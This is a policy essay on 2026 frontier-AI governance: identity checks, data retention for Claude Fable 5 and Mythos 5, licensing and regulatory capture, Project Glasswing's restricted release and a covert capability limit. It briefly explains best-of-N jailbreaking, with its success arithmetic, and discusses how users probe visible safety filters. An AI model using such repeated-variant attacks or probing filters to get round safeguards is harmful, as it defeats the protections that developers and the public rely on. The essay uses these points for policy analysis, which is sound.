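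Verification mistakes are hard to challenge. OpenAI tells applicants that its support staff can't override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. The company also removed access from some verified individuals because of a technical fault on its side. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but didn't guarantee that they would regain access. An objective test does little to help people who can't find out which part they failed. This may be tolerable while the checks only unlock extra hacking abilities, but a government that required them for every capable model would need to give reasons for refusals and allow appeals.

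### Thirty days of prompts

Some of Anthropic's business customers had an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the company didn't store their conversations with its models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) ended that arrangement for Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic would keep all prompts and outputs from these models for 30 days. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, it could keep them for up to two years if its systems flagged a violation.

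Anthropic's reason was that some attacks show up only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will get through. Suppose each version has a 1 per cent chance, independent of the others. After 300 attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent.

If a customer makes the same request 300 times in a month, software that checks each request without storing it has 300 chances to make a mistake. Storing requests for a month would let the software detect the repetition.

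By default, the company also blocked its staff from reading the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could read them in certain cases, such as after an automatic flag, and the system recorded every access in a log that the reviewers couldn't alter.

This didn't satisfy Microsoft. Its subsidiary GitHub (2026) offered Fable 5 to customers, but warned them about the stored data and left the model off by default for organisations. The Decoder, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was nonetheless restricting the model for its own employees. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* describes the worry that investigating flagged data could expose that data to a rival. Microsoft was protecting trade secrets more than anyone's personal privacy. But banks, health-care providers and law firms hold other people's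 confidential information, and Willing's (2026) *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that many of them couldn't use the new models either.

A less intrusive design appeared within three months. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system in which customers keep their conversations on their own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customers control. Software still looks for patterns across conversations, but OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of a suspected problem. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* described a similar system, designed with more than 100 customers, that also leaves customers in control of their data.

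Anthropic's system sends alerts to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. That works well against a stolen password or a rogue employee, but badly if the people reading the alerts are the ones misusing the model. OpenAI's system sends a short warning to OpenAI, which can act on it but can't see the conversation that caused it. A customer that wants to show it did nothing wrong may therefore have to hand over the material it was trying to protect.

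Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention until its new system was ready. In June it had treated the stored data as necessary, but by September it was willing to do without it for some customers for months. It may have trusted these customers or feared losing them to OpenAI. Either way, the episode suggests that a company's first account of how much data it needs for safety isn't always final. As of late November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* still listed 30 days as the default for Mythos models, with exceptions.

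People on Claude's ordinary consumer plans did not benefit from this. Anthropic designed the new system for businesses and already stored consumers' conversations before June. Large banks could negotiate over who held their data, while a person asking about a medical problem at home could only accept the terms or leave, which is the kind of imbalance that worries critics of corporate power.

### Why scope matters more than accuracy

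Checks on customers have the same problem with false alarms as workload classifiers, and dangerous customers are probably much rarer than AI training jobs. Suppose a check catches 90 per cent of dangerous customers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The numbers below are invented, but they show how much the false-alarm problem depends on which customers the company checks.

| | All customers | Very large customers only |
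|---|---|---|
| Customers checked | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| Dangerous customers among them | 10 | 2 |
| Dangerous customers flagged | 9 | about 2 |
| Innocent customers flagged | about 10,000 | about 2 |
| Chance that a flagged customer is dangerous | 1 in 1,100 | about 1 in 2 |

If a reviewer needs an hour for each flag, the first group would keep five people busy for a year, while the second would take one person a morning.

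Better software doesn't easily fix this. Cutting the rate of false flags from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would still leave about 1,000 innocent people under suspicion, alongside the same nine dangerous ones. For half of the flags to be right, the check could wrongly flag only about one innocent customer in 111,000, less than a thousandth of the 1 per cent rate. Checking only the largest customers makes roughly half of the flags right with the same software.

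But the narrow check works only because so many of the example's dangerous customers are in the small group. One in 100 of the very large customers is dangerous, compared with one in 100,000 of all customers. If danger were unrelated to size, a group of 200 would almost certainly contain no dangerous customers, and the check would still flag two innocent ones. Even in the example, the narrow check leaves the other eight dangerous customers unexamined.

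The amount of computing power a customer uses is a good guide to whether they are training a frontier model, but it reveals little about who might use a finished model to design a pathogen, since one person with an ordinary account might be enough. A company could instead look closely only at people who ask for advanced help with viruses or hacking. OpenAI's and Anthropic's trusted access programmes do roughly this, and it is easier to defend than asking every user for a passport.

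A second check with the same accuracy and unrelated mistakes would also help, reducing the 10,000 false flags to 100 while keeping eight of the nine true ones. In practice, the two checks would probably share some mistakes, because if one program flags a virologist's legitimate work, the next is likely to flag it too. Telling the virologist apart from a terrorist may require more context, such as her earlier questions. OpenAI says that looking across conversations helps distinguish legitimate work from misuse. Storing more data can therefore protect some innocent people from suspicion, but it reduces everyone's privacy.

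### What banks have found

American banks have had to report on their customers for about half a century, and Egan and Heim describe a poor early record. From 1972 to 1985 regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules, and few banks followed them. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, and also in evasion. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so people broke large sums into smaller ones until Congress made that a crime. Compute customers could evade reporting in the same way, by splitting an order between three cloud companies.

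The checks are also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a firm that sells compliance services, that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. The US figure is nearly 180 times the $229 million that the 2024 federal budget allotted to the agency that enforces the American rules. A government that looked only at the public budget would miss almost all of the cost of a KYC rule.

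Those figures measure effort, not how much crime the checks prevented or how many honest people couldn't open an account. But banks have a worrying incentive to turn away anyone who looks suspicious, because they risk a fine if they serve a criminal and lose very little if they reject an honest customer. An AI company that faced similar penalties and didn't have to explain its refusals would have the same incentive.

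Egan and Heim expect their own scheme to cost much less, because it would involve only a few rich providers and a small number of customers. That seems right if the threshold is set at GPT-4's size. It wouldn't be true of the Commerce Department's draft, which looks much more like the banking system.

Banks also have advantages that cloud companies lack. They move the money themselves, so they can see the amount and the recipient, whereas a cloud provider mostly sees that its chips are in use. Banks can also draw on an international network of 166 financial intelligence units, and nothing comparable exists for compute. Money launderers usually have to keep using banks, which gives investigators many chances to notice them, but someone planning a biological attack might need a capable model for only a few weeks. If no attack followed, it would be hard to know whether the checks had worked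 or nobody had tried.

The comparison with banks' identity checks is weakest for stored conversations. A bank record may show that someone paid a clinic, but a conversation with a model can include their symptoms, their family history and a question they were too embarrassed to ask a doctor. Banks never had to collect such details to identify their customers.

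## Whether licences and thresholds protect incumbents

Unlike identity checks, which mostly burden customers, licences burden the companies that build models, and the main worry is that they could reduce competition. They could concentrate the market because complying may cost more than a small company can afford, established companies may shape the tests, and officials may favour some applicants over others. People use "licence" for several quite different rules, and how serious each danger is depends on the rule.

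### From registration to a licence

Registration requires a developer to tell an authority that it exists and perhaps who owns it. Disclosure rules make it publish information such as its safety plan. Mandatory testing makes it examine a model, or let an outsider do so, but doesn't by itself stop the release of a model that does badly. A true licence keeps a model off the market until an authority approves it.

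A veto is a halfway arrangement in which a developer can release a model unless the authority blocks it. It differs from a licence most when the authority does nothing. An authority with too few staff would hold up even safe models under a licence, but would let even dangerous ones through under a veto.

Amodei compares AI models to aircraft, which invites people to read his June 2026 proposal as a licence. He wants a qualified third party to test every model above a compute threshold for the four dangers that could justify blocking it, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse the release if the risk was unacceptable.

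The detailed version is milder. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published alongside the essay, Anthropic (2026) would have large developers publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator to review it. An agency could act on four grounds:

1. The developer didn't complete or publish the required documents.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
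3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Developers would not need approval before each release, so this is a veto rather than a licence. Anthropic presents the veto as one option among several and accepts that governments might start with something lighter. Under OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, the evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

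American states require less than Anthropic proposes, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is voluntary.

| | Who has the heaviest duties | Registration | Outside check | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force | Developers above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | No | Optional | No |
| New York, from January 2027 | The same | Every two years | Optional | No |
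| Illinois, from January 2027 | The same | Every year | Yearly audit from 2028 | No |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | No | Outside auditor | No |
| Anthropic's proposal | Developers above 10^25 FLOP with $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | No | Independent evaluator | Yes, on listed grounds |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes closest to a licence on paper. The bill forbids large developers from building or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. But it gives the state agency no power to reject a developer, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The audit checks only whether a company has obeyed the law and followed its own published safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

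New York's law leaves more room for its requirements to grow. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new state office can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation. That could raise the cost of complying, but it is a much weaker power than the power to refuse a model.

The Accord sets out four layers of protection: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms similarly. Mascellino also notes that the Accord leaves open writing its measures into law later.

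### What complying costs

Much of the compliance work is the same for companies of any size. A company with fifty employees needs about as long to write a safety framework as one with five thousand. The figures below assume an invented compliance cost of $5 million a year and an exemption for companies with less than $500 million.

| Company's yearly budget | Share spent on complying, no exemption | Share with the exemption |
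|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | 0 |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $65 billion | 0.008% | 0.008% |

The last row represents a company roughly the size of Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (2026).

*Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), an opinion piece by the consultant Eric Miller in the Washington Examiner, objects that a ten-person start-up couldn't staff the compliance work Amodei wants. Anthropic's proposal would almost certainly exempt such a start-up. But the exemption doesn't help the company in the middle row, which would pay about 130 times as large a share of its budget as Anthropic and is much more likely than the start-up to challenge the leaders soon.

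Still, 1 per cent is small next to the other costs of competing at the frontier. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost nearly $140 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The yearly cost of complying is less than 4 per cent of that. The cost of compute keeps out far more companies than the cost of complying does. A company with a $20 million budget couldn't train a model large enough to fall under the state laws, even if those laws had no revenue threshold.

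Fixed fines also weigh more heavily on smaller companies. The maximum for a first violation in all three states is $1 million, which is about 17.5 hours' revenue for a company earning $500 million a year and about eight minutes' revenue for Anthropic. Anthropic's framework would make penalties rise with a company's worldwide revenue, which would be fairer to smaller rivals and expose Anthropic to larger fines.

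Good estimates of what frontier rules cost are scarce. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for its AI Act estimated the cost of compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. A study prepared for the Commission added €193,000 to €330,000 for a company that had to set up a quality-management system from scratch. These estimates concern products such as software that sorts job applications, so they are a poor guide to the cost for a frontier model. But they show why size helps, since a company with twenty products can spread the cost of one management system over all of them, while a company with a single product has to recover the whole amount from that product.

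Companies that comply early gain a similar advantage. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins expects developers that already meet California's and New York's rules to need only modest changes for Illinois, at least until the audits begin. A newcomer would have to build all its compliance processes at once.

Spending on compliance may also do little for safety. Amodei admits that a rigid list of requirements could easily lead a company to put 95 per cent of its compliance effort into things that turn out to hardly matter, and says Anthropic has seen this happen with its own voluntary policies.

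### The cliff at the exemption line

Critics reply that exemptions only move the problem to companies near the threshold. In the example above, a company with revenue of $499 million pays nothing and one with $501 million pays the full $5 million. A company that keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit needs another $25 million of revenue to cover the new cost, so it would be better off staying just under $500 million than growing to anywhere between $500 million and $525 million.

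The band is so narrow that a company growing as fast as Anthropic, whose revenue rose more than sevenfold between the end of 2025 and August 2026, would cross it in about a week. The threshold matters more to a slow-growing company, which might limit its growth to stay below it or sell itself to a larger company. Latham & Watkins advise developers near the threshold to prepare well in advance, so some companies will start spending on compliance before the law applies to them.

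A developer of open-weight models may earn almost nothing from them and still meet the revenue threshold, because the state laws count all of a developer's revenue, including that of its affiliates. A small laboratory inside a large retailer would therefore count as a large developer once it trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic would count only revenue from AI, but its alternative test of $1 billion a year in research spending would still cover a rich company that gives all its models away.

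The Illinois bill also adds the compute used for a model's original training to the compute a later developer uses to modify it. Read literally, this could make a small company a frontier developer if it adapts someone else's very large model. The company would have to publish a basic report and tell the state about serious incidents within 72 hours, but it wouldn't need the audit unless it also exceeded the revenue threshold. An order to restrict a model already in use, as Anthropic proposes, would be a much bigger problem for open developers, because they can't withdraw weights that others have downloaded.

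Thresholds also go out of date. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* recounts that New York's law originally applied only to models whose training compute cost more than $100 million, before legislators adopted California's definitions. A limit in dollars keeps exempting developers who spend little, while a limit in FLOP covers developers with smaller budgets as chips get cheaper, although the revenue threshold still spares most of them the heaviest duties. When Anthropic endorsed California's law, it called 10^26 FLOP an acceptable starting point and asked for regulators to have the power to update the rules. That power would let regulators correct an outdated threshold, but also change it with a particular company in mind.

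### Who writes the tests and who applies them

An authority needs a test and a pass mark to refuse a licence fairly. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha and colleagues examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and found that all four lack agreed technical standards. They also argue that making a proposal more concrete exposes conflicts between goals that had sounded compatible. Safety and competition are a good example, because almost everyone wants both, but the conflict between them emerges when someone has to set the pass mark.

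The companies already at the frontier are best able to fill the gap, since they have the models, the staff and years of test results. Under the Accord, the six signatories will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. These may be good, but they could still exclude newcomers without anyone intending it. For example, if the signatories settle on a test in which inspectors read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, a newcomer whose model works without written reasoning could fail however safe it is.

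Evaluators may be scarce too. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors in Illinois, because financial auditors often know little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. If large developers hire most of the good auditors, a newcomer may have to wait for one. Illinois developers also choose and pay their own auditors. They can't make payment depend on the result, but an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, and that a common fund could pay them. This would help newcomers as well as the public, since companies could no longer benefit from a long relationship with a friendly evaluator.

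Official discretion can hurt an established company as well as protect it, as the Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic's models showed in June. Rivals need a way to tell whether officials treat every company alike. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to President Trump to object that the government's new framework for reviewing frontier models was confidential. Without access to the criteria, a company can't show that officials applied them more strictly to it than to a competitor.

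Anthropic's framework offers several ways to limit officials' discretion. The agency might have to sue to obtain a remedy, it couldn't act on its own assessment of the risk, and it would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard. But limiting officials gives more power to the evaluators. If the developer and its evaluator both conclude that a model is acceptable, and the paperwork and the evaluator's credentials are in order, the agency can't object, even if its own scientists are alarmed. Anthropic would like a government agency to eventually be able to do the evaluations itself, which would return much of the discretion to officials.

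Delay is the simplest way for an official to favour an incumbent, even by accident. If a licence takes three months, a start-up that spends $5 million a month with nothing else to sell loses $15 million, while an established company keeps selling its previous model. This is a good reason to prefer giving the authority a veto, or a licence that takes effect automatically if the authority misses a deadline.

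### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The best evidence that regulation can concentrate a technology market comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) recorded which outside vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the law took effect, websites' use of these vendors for European visitors fell by 15 per cent. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 per cent.

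Economists usually measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding up the results. If three vendors have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a market, the index is:

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38.

A shift to market shares of 60, 25 and 15 per cent would raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by 17 per cent, to 0.445. So the change was noticeable but left many small vendors in business. The overall effects had disappeared by the end of 2018, except among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely.

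*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert et al., 2022) followed more than 110,000 websites and found that Google lost less business than other vendors under the GDPR and gained market share. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) concluded that the law caused about a third of the apps in Google's store to exit and cut the number of new apps by about half.

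The GDPR applies to small companies as well as large ones, so it is a better guide to a licence without exemptions than to the laws in California or Illinois, which exempt small companies. But Peukert and colleagues also found that websites outside the GDPR's reach cut back on vendors, and something similar could happen to exempt AI companies. A hospital choosing between an audited model and an unaudited one may pick the audited one to protect itself, and an exempt start-up would lose the sale even though it had no duty to report to the state. Or a start-up might volunteer for an audit, because a good result would reassure buyers unfamiliar with it.

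### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accuses Amodei of using fear to win rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. In August 2026 he called the proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in line for approval and that the United States would fall behind China, which he said would not accept the same limits. The prediction about queues is a fair objection to a licence but a weaker one to a veto. His point about China is odd, because Chinese regulators already withhold approval from models, and Kahn notes that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are stricter than America's.

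Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors, and pointed to the exemptions. He also said that AI tends to concentrate economic power anyway because it needs so much compute, and that open models only partly solve this. His point about the exemptions holds for start-ups but is weak for a company with $600 million in revenue.

Incumbent AI companies have not consistently pushed for licences. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI openly supported licensing in 2023, but its 2026 proposal gives evaluators no power to block a release. The industry heavily opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Amodei had mixed feelings about the bill. Legislators in New York and California later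 added compulsory outside evaluation to their bills and then removed it, in New York after fierce opposition. Illinois kept its audit requirement, and the state House voted for the bill 110 to 0. Both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, according to *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a fact sheet from the technology supplier Carahsoft.

CSIS concludes that the strictest state bills have failed, while more modest ones that mirror what companies already do have become law. Much of the industry's influence therefore seems to have gone into weakening rules. This fits the finding by Birhane and colleagues that complaints about red tape and lost innovation are the most common arguments used in regulatory capture. Anthropic is the exception, since it asks for a power that could stop its own products. By November it wanted more, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier,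 Part 2*, called for legislation that would include evaluators embedded in companies and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

A sceptic can reply that a company may gladly accept a cost if its rivals' costs are higher. Anthropic already does much of the testing it wants to make compulsory, so a competitor that doesn't would have to do more to comply. But a company trying mainly to block competitors would be unlikely to ask for fines that grow with revenue. Anthropic also opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes something at least as strong, and says that complying with a federal law shouldn't protect a company from being sued. These positions would cost Anthropic money without doing much to keep competitors out of the market.

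Even if Anthropic did gain, that wouldn't show that the rule was bad. In the late 1980s DuPont, the world's largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, came to support international limits on them, and it stood to profit from selling the substitutes. The limits were still worth having, because the ozone layer mattered more than DuPont's market share. Investors who would profit from an unregulated AI industry could likewise be right that a regulator would do more harm than good. A company's interest is a reason to read its proposal closely and to ask whether a version that helped the company less would protect the public just as well.

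Kahn defends regulation by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite all its rules for them. The comparison understates the risk to competition in AI. Diners would hardly notice if food-safety rules closed one restaurant in twenty, but there are so few frontier developers that losing even one would matter. AI regulators therefore have more reason than health inspectors to care about who leaves the market.

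Exemptions are the obvious way to keep smaller competitors in the market, and for now they add little risk, because an exempt company can rarely afford to train a dangerous model. That will change if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Anthropic's framework anticipates this and suggests that a threshold based on capability may eventually have to replace one based on compute. If that threshold also replaced the revenue test, a start-up with a $20 million budget and a model that could help someone make a pathogen would have to pay for the same tests as everyone else, which would again take 25 per cent of its budget.

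## Whether the strongest models should go only to selected users

In April 2026 Anthropic released a model that was unusually good at hacking, but only to about 50 organisations. No licensing law required this restriction. In June it released a related model to the public, with the hidden limit on AI research that Konwinski later criticised.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would use them less responsibly. The company wanted maintainers of important software to have the model first, so that they could fix flaws in it before attackers had an equally good tool.

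The eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

The company reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to complete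 control of the machine.

By late May Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to the first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In the company's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos rated 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as serious. Repairs went much more slowly. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the roughly 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked the company to slow down.

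If the unchecked reports are about as accurate as the checked ones, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Even if maintainers made all 75 repairs in the six weeks after the launch, fixing 3,900 at that rate would take about six years. Anthropic expected repairs to speed up, since many of its reports were recent. Still, a head start of a few months helps defenders much less if they fix flaws far more slowly than the model finds them.

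On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, from more than fifteen countries and from industries such as power, water and health care. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on any of these organisations' software could be catastrophic and, for most of them, could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

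A week later the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected users. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable has filters that pass risky requests, such as those about hacking, to a weaker model. Since then Anthropic has mostly restricted who can use the model without filters, while everyone else can still use it for ordinary work. This considerably reduces the harm to competition, but public safety then depends on the filters.

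Mythos has also become cheaper and available to more users. In October Anthropic set up three tiers of access for security work. Anthropic says business customers can apply for any of them, while independent researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for one called Defense Access. By late November Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.2 to vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences, subject to its rules on stored data. Prices started at $8 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Anthropic had planned to charge for Mythos Preview.

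### What Schneier and Lie object to

Within ten days of the launch, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist David Lie criticised the project in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on Schneier on Security. They accept that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly and that it makes sense to let the largest software vendors fix their products first. But they object that a private company was deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. If it overlooked the software in a hospital or a power grid, the people who depend on that software would suffer the consequences without having had any say.

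They also complain that outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's claims. The company had reported that security contractors agreed with Mythos's severity ratings in 89 per cent of 198 cases, but it hadn't disclosed how often the model raised false alarms before anyone filtered its reports. A small team can use a model that gives 110 warnings if 100 are right, but only a large team of experts can use one that gives 10,000 warnings to find the same 100 flaws.

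The May figures partly address this, because only about one in eleven of the checked reports was wrong. But Anthropic chose which figures to publish. Schneier and Lie want independent audits and a requirement that companies disclose overall results, which would also cover companies with less flattering figures.

Language models work best on software like that in their training data, such as popular browsers, so Schneier and Lie expect Mythos to be weaker on medical devices, industrial controls and regional banks' systems. An attacker who knows one of those systems well could make up for the model's weakness. Engineers with the same knowledge might defend the system, but most of them had no access to Mythos. Schneier and Lie want funded places for academic and civil-society researchers.

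Anthropic has since met some of this criticism, though it still decides who gets access. The June expansion covered several of the missing industries, and individuals can now apply. In August the company also promised $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

### Whether public models could do the same

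Like identity checks, restricted release does little for security if public models are just as capable. Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding flaws, tested this soon after the launch. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how he gave small, cheap models the code that contained some of Anthropic's showcase flaws. All eight models, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens, detected a severe flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. One of them also worked out the much subtler OpenBSD flaw in full.

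Fort had made the task much easier for the models by picking out the right piece of code beforehand. When he later gave six of them the repaired FreeBSD code, only one consistently identified it as safe.

Semgrep, another security company, set a harder task in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five public models the whole file containing each flaw and ran each model eight times. None found either flaw reliably, though most did better when shown only the relevant function. Vidoc Security had more success by dividing the code into chunks for the models to review. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts but found it in all three of Vidoc's. GPT-5.4 never found it, and neither model fully reproduced the FFmpeg finding. How people organise the search evidently matters a great deal, as well as which model they use.

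In a later test, an open-weight model did better than Mythos at finding one class of flaw, according to Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*. The comparison was rough because Semgrep graded Mythos by a different method, and Mythos was looking for many other kinds of flaw at the same time.

An attacker who has found a flaw still needs an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Fort didn't have his models build one, but he asked them how to fit an attack of more than 1,000 bytes into a space of about 304. None produced Mythos's solution, which was to split the attack across 15 messages, though some gave plausible alternatives that he didn't test.

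Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, combined about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure exploit-writing. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. Epoch AI is less certain about the model's ability to find flaws. In May, 21 major organisations recorded more than three and a half times as many serious flaws as their 2025 baseline, but Project Glasswing had also greatly increased spending on the search. In curl, a heavily checked piece of open-source software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

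The evidence is therefore better for restricting help with exploits than for restricting help with finding flaws, and it supports a delay of months more than a permanent limit. Schneier and Lie cite AISLE's work as a reason to doubt how much of an advance Mythos was, but the less Mythos adds, the less the excluded specialists have lost. Their doubt and their complaint about exclusion can both be partly right if, as Epoch AI thinks, Mythos raises fewer false alarms, which would especially help a hospital with a tiny security team.

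### The hidden limit in Fable 5

On page 13 of the 319-page system card for Fable 5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards and was published on 9 June, Anthropic disclosed that Fable would be less effective at "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large language models or designing AI chips. Fable would keep answering these requests, but Anthropic might alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activity or make small changes to its weights, without telling the user. For hacking requests, by contrast, Fable switched to a weaker model and told the user. The company estimated that the restriction on LLM development would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026).

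The limit affected only three requests in 10,000, but its secrecy affected far more people, because any AI researcher who got a poor answer would have to wonder whether the idea was bad, the model had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had weakened the model. Critics also worried that the limit would prevent academics from measuring the model's abilities, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

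The measure drew fierce criticism, including from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling it "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who had warned in 2023 that restrictions would concentrate power, objected that the leading laboratory was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's.

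Anthropic apologised the next day and promised to make the limit visible. Its explanation, reproduced in a second post by Willison (2026), was that users can probe a visible filter for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden filter could be narrower and block fewer harmless requests by mistake, and the company warned that the visible version might make more mistakes. The lower error rate was a real advantage, but nobody could detect the mistakes the hidden filter did make.

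Anthropic kept the limit but stopped hiding it. According to the revised *System Card* (2026), Fable's filters checked for frontier AI development, hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train another model). In the ordinary apps, a flagged request went to an older Claude model and the user got a notice. Programmers who connected to Fable directly got a refusal with a reason. The filters were also imprecise at first. A journalist at Understanding AI triggered one by asking "What is protein?", though the question got a normal answer by the following day.

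### A safeguard or a way to exclude rivals

Anthropic said it was worried about helping other developers build dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". This precaution is sensible to someone who expects AI to take over much of AI research. A model that can do much of the work of designing its successor could help a careless laboratory catch up before anyone has learned to control the result.

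But every developer the limit was meant to slow down was also a competitor. Anthropic's terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, and the company presented the limit partly as a way to enforce that ban. Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the limit had more to do with Anthropic's competitive position than with safety. He asks why a company so concerned about AI research hadn't built a visible filter for it, as it had for biology.

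Some of the evidence favours Anthropic. The company had described the same worry in a risk report in February, so it didn't invent the reason after the protests. It also disclosed the measure itself, which is evidence against a secret attempt to sabotage rivals. However, the same system card concluded that the model was well below Anthropic's own engineers at AI research and hadn't caused a lasting doubling in the pace of the company's progress. This makes it less clear why Anthropic couldn't delay the limit until it had a proper filter. One heading in the card calls the measure "competitive use safeguards", which is only weak evidence of a motive.

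Anthropic's treatment of a rival with equally good safeguards would be a better test of why it restricts access. If the purpose is safety, that rival should be able to earn full access, as a vetted security team can. Anthropic's page on Mythos 5.2 lists verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences but none for AI development. A rule that excludes AI developers regardless of their safeguards looks more like a way to protect a business.

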